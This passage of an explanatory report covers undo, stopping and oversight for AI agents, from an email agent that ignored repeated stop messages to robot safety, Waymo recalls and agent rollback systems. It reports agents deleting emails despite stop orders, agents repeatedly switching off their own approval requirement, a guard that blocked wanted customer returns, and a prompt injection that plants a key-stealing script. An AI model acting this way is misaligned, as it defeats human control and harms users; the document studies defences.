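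Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Yue says the instruction to wait was lost during compaction. The agent then began deleting emails, and one of its commands was meant to bin everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep.

Yue's screenshots show four messages sent from a phone in about three minutes:

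| Time | Yue's message |
|---|---|
| 6:00 | A question about what the agent was doing |
| 6:01 | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

The agent carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

The orders probably failed because OpenClaw recognised only certain exact messages as a command to abort. Another user told Yue that "stop" alone would have worked, and PC Gamer notes that Yue never sent it alone. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that also recognised "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". OpenClaw's help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, now lists all three orders that Yue sent.

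By default, current versions pass any other message to the model while it works. In one common set-up, the message arrives only after the agent finishes the tool calls it has already requested, according to OpenClaw. "Leave my emails alone" isn't on the list, so it would reach the model as one more instruction, possibly after another batch of deletions. A stop button that ends the program doesn't depend on the user's wording or the model's response.

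The story rests on Yue's own account and screenshots, and PC Gamer notes that it may not be real. The changes to the stop phrases make it more believable. It is less clear how much damage the agent did. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, and the posts that Willison and PC Gamer quote don't mention any permanent loss. The agent's commands moved messages to Gmail's bin, which normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to reverse the deletions even though interruptibility failed.

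Yue's rule about waiting existed only in the conversation, and compaction removed it. If the agent's credentials had allowed it to read emails but not delete them, losing the rule would have done no harm.

### Getting money back through a card dispute

The law can sometimes undo a purchase by making somebody return the money. US credit-card rules are a clear example. They mainly protect consumers, so the desk lamp from the web shop is a better test of them than the boxes.

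The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes these rules as part of Regulation Z. CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* lists seven kinds of billing error. They include charges by somebody who had no authority to use the card, goods that the buyer didn't accept, goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and mistakes in the card issuer's arithmetic. The buyer doesn't have to complain to the seller first, but does have to meet a deadline:

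| Deadline | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the error | The buyer's written notice must reach the issuer |
| 30 days after the issuer receives the notice | The issuer must acknowledge it in writing, unless it has already settled the dispute |
| Two complete billing cycles after the notice, and at most 90 days | The issuer must correct the error or explain why there wasn't one |

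In the meantime, the buyer can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not try to collect it or report it as overdue. If the issuer credits the buyer and the time limit passes, it generally can't take the credit back, even if it later finds evidence that there was no error.

These are strong rights, but they cover only certain faults. A buyer can dispute a lamp that arrives late, goes to the wrong address or isn't the one ordered. A buyer who accepts the lamp and then finds it ugly or badly made can't use this procedure, because it excludes disputes about the quality of accepted goods.

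Suppose the user's agent ordered the wrong lamp, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. The user might argue that nobody authorised the purchase. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But if the cardholder gives the card to a person who then exceeds their authority, the cardholder is liable until the issuer learns that this person may no longer use it. The rule's examples of such a person are a family member and a coworker, but Goodwin thinks the standard is arguably broad enough to cover an AI agent. If the agent stayed within its authority, the user's argument is even weaker.

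The user might instead refuse to accept the lamp. This argument is harder to rule out, because the list of billing errors includes goods "not accepted" and state law decides what counts as acceptance. But in the CFPB's example, the buyer refuses the goods because they don't match the contract, and this lamp does match it. Goodwin expects some buyers to present simple regret as a problem with acceptance or delivery. When such a claim succeeds, the seller usually bears the loss despite having done nothing wrong.

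Regulation Z gives buyers a separate route when the seller won't settle a dispute. The buyer can raise the same claims against the card issuer as against the seller, up to the amount still unpaid. With some exceptions, the purchase must have cost more than $50 and taken place in the buyer's home state or within 100 miles of the buyer's address. For an online order, state or other law determines where the purchase took place. This route doesn't create a new claim, so it doesn't help if the seller has kept to the contract.

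Other ways of paying offer less protection. According to Goodwin, when a consumer gives an agent the login details for a bank account, American law presumes that the agent's transfers are authorised, even if the consumer didn't intend them.

Companies also have fewer rights. BankersOnline's *Billing Error Claims for Business Card Accounts* (2019) advises that the handling of billing errors on business cards depends on the card issuer's own rules. The $50 limit on liability for unauthorised use does cover companies, but a company with ten or more employee cards from the same issuer can agree to different terms. If the shop pays for its boxes by bank transfer, none of the card rules apply.

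### Mistakes made with electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act sounds more promising because it names "electronic agents". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 US states have adopted this 1999 model law. It defines an electronic agent as any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, which includes an ordinary online checkout and probably a modern AI agent. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that such an AI agent can probably commit its user to a purchase.

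Section 10 covers errors. The Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*, lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them.

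Suppose a customer types 10 lamps instead of 1, and the shop's website takes the order without showing a confirmation page. The customer has a right to cancel if they act quickly and send the lamps back. They don't have this right if the website showed a confirmation page, so shops have a good reason to include one.

This rule is a poor fit for a purchase by the user's own agent. It covers an error by an individual, but here the agent made the error. The electronic agent "of another person" is the shop's checkout, not the user's agent. The checkout probably offered a chance to correct the order, and the user's agent clicked past it. Section 10 leaves such cases to other law, including the law of mistake, and to the contract.

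Some lawyers read the section more broadly. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) says it lets customers reverse a transaction if the AI agent gave them no means to prevent or correct the error, and the Future of Privacy Forum takes a similar view. That reading might work if a court treated the shopping agent as belonging to its provider, and the user's unclear instruction as the individual's error. But the user would still be asking the shop to take back a correct order because of a fault in someone else's software. The narrower reading follows the wording more closely.

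Another part of section 10 lets the two sides agree on a security procedure for detecting errors. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* suggests that a customer and a shop could agree on a spending limit for the customer's agent. If the shop ignored the limit and accepted a larger order, the customer might have grounds to reverse it. The provision isn't limited to individuals, so the shop and its box supplier could agree to check every invoice against the order number and price. But both sides have to agree on the procedure beforehand, and a wrong purchase below the spending limit would still stand.

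Neither set of rules therefore gives a clear right to reverse a purchase that an agent made within its authority. The buyer can still use the seller's returns policy or make a claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin considers the outcome of such a claim unsettled and expects it to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Its example is an agent that books a flight meeting every condition the user set, but with only one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The user never mentioned connection times because no sensible person would have booked that flight.

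## What remains when an agent acts on the physical world?

A refund can make up for a wrong purchase because any £20 is as good as any other. Suppose the online shop also uses an AI model to control a robot arm that packs desk lamps. If the arm drops a lamp and breaks it, the shop can send the customer another one, but nobody can restore the broken lamp.

### Why nobody can exactly undo a physical action

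Waghmare and Sufi's first condition for exact restoration is a full record of the earlier state. Such a record is enough to recreate a file, because a file consists only of its contents, but even a detailed scan of a glass lamp can't restore the lamp once it has shattered. Some physical actions, such as moving a lamp from one shelf to another, are nearly reversible. Cutting, gluing, heating and mixing usually aren't, and every movement uses electricity and wears the motors a little.

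Physical actions can also hurt people. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, that braked from 17 mph but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. A software update might help Waymo's cars brake sooner in the future, but it can't undo an injury.

Finally, the physical world keeps changing while an agent decides, so waiting can affect the outcome. A coding agent can spend two minutes on its next step and find its files unchanged. But a car at 40 mph travels about 36 metres in two seconds, so a model that takes two seconds to respond is reacting to road the car has already passed.

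### What three machines keep

The table compares the shop's arm with a driverless car and an automated laboratory, where robots mix, heat and measure samples while software chooses the next experiment.

| Property | Robot arm | Driverless car | Automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Mostly kept: sensors record movements, but may miss a cracked lamp | Mostly kept: cameras and logs record the journey | Mostly kept: instruments record what they measure, but may miss contamination |
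| Reversibility | Partly kept: the arm can put back an undamaged object | Lost once the car has affected other people | Lost for used materials, though the laboratory can repeat the experiment with new ones |
| Containment | Kept if the arm works behind a fence | Mostly lost, because the car shares the road | Kept until a sample or gas leaves the equipment |
| Checkability | Kept for results that a machine can measure, such as weight | Weak, because one safe journey proves little about the next | Kept where an instrument can test the product |
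| Attribution | Kept if the controller logs its commands | Kept if the company logs the software version and any human advice | Kept if each sample has a record |
| Interruptibility | Kept, if the arm has a safe way to stop | Partly kept: the car has to reach a safe place | Varies, because a reaction can continue after the robots stop |

Containment differs most among these systems. The arm and the laboratory can work away from people, but a car is useful only on real roads, much as a shopping agent has to use a real shop.

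A laboratory's own measurements can also overstate its success. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the X-ray data and argued that the automated analysis had misidentified most of the products and that none of the materials was new. Outsiders could make that argument only because the laboratory had kept and published its data.

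### How to stop a machine safely

A robot with an AI model can inherit several safeguards that engineers developed for dangerous factory machines long before factories had AI. According to Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, every robot cell (a robot and its work area) needs both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Sensors usually trigger the protective stop when somebody comes too close, and a person triggers the emergency stop by pressing a button.

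Engineers sort machine stops into three standard categories, not all of which cut the power at once. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* takes the categories from the American standard NFPA 79, and a European standard, EN 60204-1, uses the same three.

| Category | What happens | What it means for the shop's arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off immediately | The joints brake as fast as they can, and the arm may leave its planned path |
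| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | The arm stays on its path while it slows down |
| 2 | The machine makes a controlled stop and the power stays on | The arm holds its position and can resume quickly |

The warning about leaving the path comes from a robot-arm manual, ManualsLib's *Glossaries*. The sensor manufacturer wenglor says in *Stop Category* that engineers may use stop categories 0 and 1 in an emergency, but not category 2.

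A category 0 stop is the simplest and doesn't depend on the control software, but a machine without power can still be dangerous. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns that an arm can drop on a worker if its hydraulic system loses pressure. If the shop's arm holds lamps by suction, the lamp may fall when the pump stops. In a laboratory, cutting the power could stop the cooling while a reaction is still producing heat.

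Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what a safe state is and how the machine will reach it, even after a fault. For the arm, this could mean spring-loaded brakes that close when the power fails and a gripper that stays shut without electricity. Stopping a software agent raises some of the same problems, but without the risk of something falling on someone.

A driverless car's safe state is called the minimal risk condition, a stable stop that the car should reach when it can't or shouldn't finish a journey. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4, which means they drive without a person ready to take over, but only in certain areas or conditions. A note in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that such a car has to handle its own failures and make its own safe stop.

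A car that stops in the wrong place can become a hazard. When a power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a lane, but it requires the car to keep steering, sensing its surroundings and choosing a route after something has gone wrong.

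#### Fences, speed and force

An interlock connects a safeguard to the machine's controls. If a worker opens the gate in the arm's fence, for example, the interlock stops the arm. Other installations use light beams, pressure-sensitive mats or scanners to detect people.

Some robot arms work beside people without a fence. OSHA describes two main ways to make this safer, which a company can combine. The first slows the arm as a person approaches and stops it before contact. The second allows contact but limits the arm's speed, force and pressure to prevent injury. The permitted force depends on the part of the body, and the installer has to prevent contact with the face, temples and throat.

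While a worker programs a robot arm by hand, the arm may move no faster than 25 centimetres per second. The worker must also hold a three-position switch in its middle position. The arm stops if the worker lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either.

Restarting needs as much care as stopping. In one accident OSHA describes, a worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot, which resumed its program and hit the worker.

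### Which safeguards assume a fixed program?

An industrial robot normally repeats movements that somebody has programmed and checked. OSHA calls its movements predictable as long as the environment and the objects it handles stay the same, although rare steps in a complex program can still surprise workers. A robot controlled by a general AI model is harder to predict, because a shop might ask it to pack a lamp in the morning and kitchen knives in the afternoon, and the model could choose a new route for each item.

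| Safeguard | What it relies on | What changes with a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Somebody notices the danger in time | People have less idea of which movement to expect |
| Fence with an interlock | The machine stays inside | Little, unless the robot can move around the building |
| Mechanical limit on the arm's reach | The arm stays bolted in place | Little, for the same reason |
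| Limit on force | A known tool and load | The limit has to suit the most dangerous object the arm could pick up |
| Risk assessment | A known list of tasks | The list is out of date once the model gets a new task |

The fence and the mechanical limit remain the most effective safeguards because they work regardless of why the robot moves. OSHA defines a limiting device as one that stops the robot independently of its control program. Such a device would stop a bad movement whether an AI model or a programmer's error caused it.

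Force limits are less dependable, because an arm that can safely bump into a person while holding a cardboard box could injure them with the same force while holding a knife. OSHA warns that even low-energy robots that look harmless can have very dangerous uses, and it advises companies to recheck their settings when the object changes. A model that can choose what to pick up may change the object hundreds of times a day. The shop could restrict the arm to approved objects, but it would give up some of the flexibility it wanted from a general model.

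The model also shouldn't be able to alter its own limits. At Bashi AI, agents with access to the protection settings repeatedly switched off the approval requirement. A robot's safety controller should therefore be separate from the model, with settings that only authorised people can change. OSHA recommends comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the settings, to check whether anybody has changed the settings since the last inspection.

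### The school-bus recall

A driverless car can't rely on a fence or a fixed list of situations, so its safety depends much more on software. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but then drove past them while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop signs were still out. This is illegal in Texas, where several of the incidents happened, because children may be crossing.

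Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Regression tests are meant to catch this kind of fault, in which a change to one part of the software makes an older part malfunction.

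Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, identified the fault in October and updated all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. Because Waymo owns all the cars, nobody had to take one to a garage. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was an adequate remedy, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was complete. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin, Texas, and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one violation, the car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

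The update may have helped despite these figures. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the later incidents may come from a longer period, and NHTSA's notice doesn't give the number of times the cars encountered a school bus. The incidents could also have had different causes.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A software change made the previous November was designed to make the car wait instead of clearing the way, but it couldn't prevent a person from giving the wrong answer. The mistake would have done no harm if the car had waited until the signs folded away.

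#### What an update can fix

Waymo has announced two more recalls since then. In both, it restricted where the cars could drive before it had a permanent fix.

| Recall | Vehicles or systems | Fault | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars moved off too early | A software update |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | On faster roads, cars could slow for dangerous water without stopping | Limits on driving where and when floods were likely |
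| Closed construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars could enter a closed section of freeway and continue at speed | Limits on freeway driving |

In the case behind the flood recall, an empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo imposed the new limits the same day but was still developing the final remedy in May. Waymo took a similar approach to construction zones, according to NHTSA's notice. That recall covered more than 3,800 cars, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Waymo to recall over 3,800 robotaxis* (2026).

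Restricting where the cars can drive works like taking credentials away from a software agent. It can prevent harm before anyone fully understands the fault, but it also prevents useful journeys. An update can then change the behaviour of thousands of cars within days. Neither measure can undo a collision, and an update can introduce a new fault just as quickly, as the August release did.

### Simulation as a substitute for a sandbox

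A coding agent can practise on an exact copy of the shop's program, but nobody can copy a warehouse or a city exactly, so developers use simulators, programs that calculate how a machine and its surroundings would behave. A simulated arm can drop ten thousand lamps, and the developer can reset the simulated warehouse after each one. But the simulator may get friction, worn parts or people's behaviour wrong, and an arm that looks safe in simulation may not be safe in the real warehouse. Engineers call the difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap.

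In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team tested a newer kind of simulator in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. It uses a video model to generate what the robot's cameras would show after each movement, instead of calculating physical forces. The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of the robot's control model and five tasks. The simulator predicted which versions would perform better, including with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. The team also used it to look for unsafe behaviour without putting anyone at risk.

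Simulation is useful for choosing between models and finding faults early. Predicting how often a robot will injure someone is much harder. A simulator can rank eight versions correctly and still be wrong about how often each one fails. Injuries should also be rare, and researchers can't deliberately injure people to check the prediction.

Ordinary tests before release have limits too. Waymo says it validated its school-bus update before deploying it, but most of the reported incidents came afterward. A test of how the car responds to a bus would also have missed the remote assistant's mistake unless it included a person who could give the wrong answer.

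Manufacturers are cautious about transferring results even from one real robot to another. OSHA says identical machines in the same factory should each have their own risk assessment, since one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway. If a robot arm may touch people, the installer has to measure the force and pressure of the contact. A simulator can help the installer decide which contacts to measure first, but it shouldn't replace the measurement.

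### Teaching an agent to avoid what it can't undo

Researchers have also tried to make agents avoid irreversible actions on their own. Robots that learn by trial and error need to start again after each attempt, and a person often has to put everything back. In *Leave No Trace*, Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to learn one set of behaviours for the task and another for returning to the start. The agent also learned to estimate how likely it was to get back from any position. If the estimate fell too low, it abandoned the task and went back while it still could.

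In simulated tasks, the method greatly reduced the number of resets that needed a person. The agent also entered fewer states it couldn't return from, though it still entered some because it had to learn the estimate from experience. The method judges success by whether the agent gets back to its starting state, so it could count a run as successful even if a robot arm had scratched a lamp, as long as the arm returned to its starting position and its sensors didn't detect the scratch.

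Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, addressed damage to the surroundings more directly. Their agent loses points when its action makes other states harder to reach. For each possible state, the method compares how easily the agent could reach it after doing nothing with how easily it can reach it after the action:

Penalty = the average, over all states, of any reachability that the action has removed

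Suppose a lamp can be on the shelf, in a box, on the floor or broken, and a state's reachability is 1 if the agent can get the lamp into it and 0 if it can't. Putting the lamp in a box incurs no penalty, since the agent can take it out again. Breaking it makes three of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is ¾.

A penalty for side effects can lead an agent to undo its own work, depending on what the result is compared with. In one example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the result with a world in which the agent never acted and the vase broke, the agent can reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

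Later work extended both ideas. Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, trained a real robot hand on several tasks that could undo one another, so the hand could keep practising without a person resetting it. Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced the list of states with a set of other goals and penalised the agent for changing its ability to achieve them.

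Researchers have tested side-effect penalties mostly in small simulated worlds, where software can represent everything that matters. A warehouse has far too many states to list, and a penalty can't protect something the agent doesn't represent, such as a worker's hand behind a box. The penalties might lead a robot arm to attempt fewer dangerous movements, but the warehouse would still need a fence and an emergency stop.

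### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and the system must come "to a halt in a safe state". A robot arm that dropped its load when stopped would meet this requirement poorly.

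The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, an amending law from July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, including safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also changed how the duty applies to machines such as the shop's arm. The AI Act's high-risk rules would have applied to them alongside the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. To avoid the overlap, the Omnibus made the Machinery Regulation the main law for AI in machines, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The European Commission must now add requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's, including those in Article 14, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus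 changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, but EUROGIP notes that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will therefore apply without these additions for about a year and a half. It already addresses many of the same issues, with separate requirements for normal, operational and emergency stops, and for the failure of a power supply or network connection. It also requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", according to the European Parliament's summary.

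That last rule covers the component that keeps people safe, which may not be the model that chooses the movements. If a general model plans the arm's route and a conventional controller enforces the limits, using the model probably wouldn't make the outside assessment compulsory. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the two separate, which is also the safer design.

Driverless cars come under the EU's vehicle-approval laws, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly either. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, so it may not cover some automated laboratories.

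## Can undo be rebuilt outside software development?

Replacing a broken lamp is a form of compensation. Businesses have long repaired mistakes this way, and since the 1980s programmers have used the same idea in software that deals with banks, warehouses and other systems it doesn't control. Researchers are now adapting it for AI agents.

### Undoing an order one step at a time

In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a way to handle tasks too long for one database transaction. A programmer splits the task into steps that each become final on their own, and writes a compensating action for every step. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

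Suppose an American hotel orders 100 desk lamps from the online shop at $40 each. The shop reserves the lamps, charges the hotel's card $4,000, emails a confirmation and tells the warehouse to dispatch the order. The warehouse then finds that a leak has soaked the boxes, so the last step fails. A database rollback can't reach the card company or the hotel's inbox, so the saga works backwards from the email:

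| Completed step | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation email | Email a cancellation | The hotel has read the first message and may have thrown out its old lamps |
| Card payment | Refund $4,000 | The hotel waits for its money, and the shop may lose the card fee |
| Stock reservation | Release the 100 lamps | Some customers saw "out of stock" and bought elsewhere |

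If the payment company charges 3% and keeps its fee after a refund, the shop loses $120 on an order it never sent. The last compensating action also puts 100 wet lamps back on sale, because the programmer wrote it for customers who change their minds and didn't consider a leak.

A compensating action can also fail. If the refund request gets no reply, the software has to try again without refunding the hotel twice.

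Agents make sagas harder to write. A normal ordering program follows the same steps every time, so a programmer can write a compensating action for each one in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so it may take one that has no compensating action.

### Acting first and undoing later

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for giving agents an undo. They argue that people should usually judge the result of an agent's actions instead of approving each action beforehand, because results are easier to check. They accept that for some work, such as an audit report, people may need to check the process too. Letting an agent act first makes sense only if the user can undo the action or the possible damage is small.

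Their program, GoEX, keeps a list that pairs actions with their reverses. Developers can fill in the list, or a language model can write a reverse for each new action. GoEX then records whether the reverse worked, so it can avoid a bad one next time. The paper's philosophy is to "allow the LLM to be wrong at most once". One failed reverse is acceptable if it leaves a file misplaced, but expensive if it fails to recover a $4,000 payment.

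For databases and folders, GoEX can rely on transactions and Git instead. It can also test a model-written reverse action in a container, on a small imitation of the real data. This test would catch a reverse action that doesn't work, but it would probably miss one that erases a colleague's later changes, because nobody else edits the data in the container.

One of the paper's examples of undo is deleting a Slack message. If anyone has already read the message, deleting it is compensation, not exact restoration. Where no undo exists, as with email, GoEX limits the agent's access. A user might let the agent read email but not send it, or let it order a pizza, despite the risk of a wrong address, but not use a bank account. GoEX provides credentials for a service when the service's name appears in the user's request, a crude method that developers can replace.

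The paper describes a design but reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how often a model writes a reverse action that works.

### Who writes the compensating action?

SagaLLM, a system from 2025, stays closer to the original saga. According to *POLAR*, a language model writes SagaLLM's compensating actions while it plans the task, and the system runs them in reverse order after a failure. Programmers therefore don't have to anticipate every step. But the model can misunderstand a step and its reverse in the same way, and the operator may only find out after something has gone wrong.

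POLAR relies on people instead, applying their rules before the agent acts. For each tool that changes something, a person records whether another tool fully reverses it, reverses it under certain conditions, offsets it at a loss, or can't reverse it at all. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR looks for a way to undo it and scores it from 0 to 1. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If refunding the hotel scored 0.85 and the confirmation email scored 0, a plan containing both would score 0.

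In the experiments, POLAR blocked every call that scored below 0.8. The agents handled customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company in τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. The researchers tested six models in all three businesses, attempting 150 runs for each combination, and compared the average task score with and without POLAR.

POLAR raised the score in eight of the 18 combinations. The clearest gains were on airline tasks, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On shop tasks, five of the six models did worse, and GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR most often blocked the call that accepts a return, though customers may well have wanted those returns.

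Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. For one model, the researchers tested a version that had no usable rules for reversing anything, so it refused nearly every change. This version improved the score by 0.087, while the full system, which judged what the agent could undo, improved it by 0.080 in a comparable run. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much harm either version prevented.

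The same experiments tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's method, which beat the unguarded agent in seven of the 18 combinations. This version wasn't a faithful copy, so the result is weak evidence about SagaLLM itself.

### Holding actions back

An action that never leaves the agent's own system needs no compensation. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. It puts the agent's file changes in a separate copy, much as YoloFS does, and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. When the task ends, Cordon checks everything together, then releases or discards it.

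Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the message may leak the key. Cordon can block the message because it has recorded that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs.

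The researchers wrote 45 workflows that each included a harmful action, such as changing a sensitive file or deleting too many others. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built both the workflows and the adapted defences, so the result mainly shows that Cordon handles the kinds of problem it was designed for.

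They also compared ways of recovering from five scripted failures, in 15 trials. After Cordon's rollback, the task could continue in all 15. After Git's restore or reset command alone, it never could, largely because these commands leave untracked files behind. Adding Git's clean-up command allowed the task to continue in 12 trials, and the remaining failures came from changed file permissions. Cordon didn't noticeably reduce success on ordinary tasks. When Cordon asked for approval and always received it, the average workflow time rose from 26 to 31 seconds.

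Holding everything until the end doesn't suit every task. The shop discovered the leak only by telling the warehouse to dispatch the lamps, which is also an outside action. If the shop wants to confirm the card payment before it dispatches anything, the payment can't wait in the outbox either.

#### Deciding what can wait

In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) distinguish actions that can wait from those that can't. Their system, Kairos, runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks the file changes and network requests that leave it, including those made by scripts the agent wrote. A policy set by the operator decides most cases immediately. If the policy can't decide, Kairos holds the action and gives the agent a stand-in reply so it can keep working. A second AI model or a person later releases or refuses the action. When the agent needs the real reply, Kairos has to get a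 decision before it sends the request.

Waiting gives the decision-maker more evidence. Suppose an online guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs on every Git commit. Many projects use such scripts, so the request looks harmless. Kairos holds the new file and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits, the script tries to send a private key to a stranger. The policy blocks the transfer, and the second model now has good reason to discard the script.

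Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan in advance | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

A version of Kairos that refused every uncertain action instead of holding it completed only 42.7% of the ordinary tasks and was no safer. This is the best evidence here that holding an action is better than deciding immediately. But GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones resist such attacks much better on their own, so Kairos would probably help them less.

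Holding actions also disrupts a task more as it goes on and more actions are held. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, agents under attack kept 90% of their usual success when they had to continue past one held action, but only 62% after two or more. Later steps may depend on a held action that hasn't happened yet. Kairos can't remove a stand-in reply from the agent's memory, so when it refuses an action, it has to tell the agent that the action never took place.

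### Taking the agent back as well

AgentRewind, which Zhuang and colleagues built for engineering tasks, does restore the agent's memory. It saves the conversation and the project files each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck chooses an earlier point and writes a short note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the conversation and files from that point and adds the note.

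In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately faulty and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote the faulty files. Without AgentRewind, one agent tried to recreate the files but failed because the copies weren't exact. Another started over, which recovered the files but lost its repairs, and never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the tool, kept its repairs and finished the task.

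On the researchers' own benchmark of 82 such tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which they didn't build, the rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. After each failed attempt, the first benchmark also provided a description of a requirement the agents hadn't met. Such feedback is often missing in real work, and without it an agent may not know it has made a mistake and so have no reason to go back.

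Without the note, success fell to 51.2%, which is worse than never going back. A restored agent that has forgotten its mistake can easily repeat it. Wang and colleagues had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

The six systems differ in what they save and in how long they wait:

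| System | What it saves | When an outside action happens | Who writes the undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEX | Pairs of actions and reverses | Immediately, unless a database transaction holds it | Developers or a model |
| SagaLLM | Checkpoints and compensating actions | As each step runs | A model |
| POLAR | Rules on which tools reverse which | Immediately, if the rules show a way back | People, before the agent starts |
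| Cordon | File changes, waiting actions and the origin of each result | After the whole task passes its checks | Nobody: it discards the waiting actions |
| Kairos | File and network activity, and where values came from | Immediately if the policy allows, otherwise after a model or person approves | Nobody: it discards the held actions |
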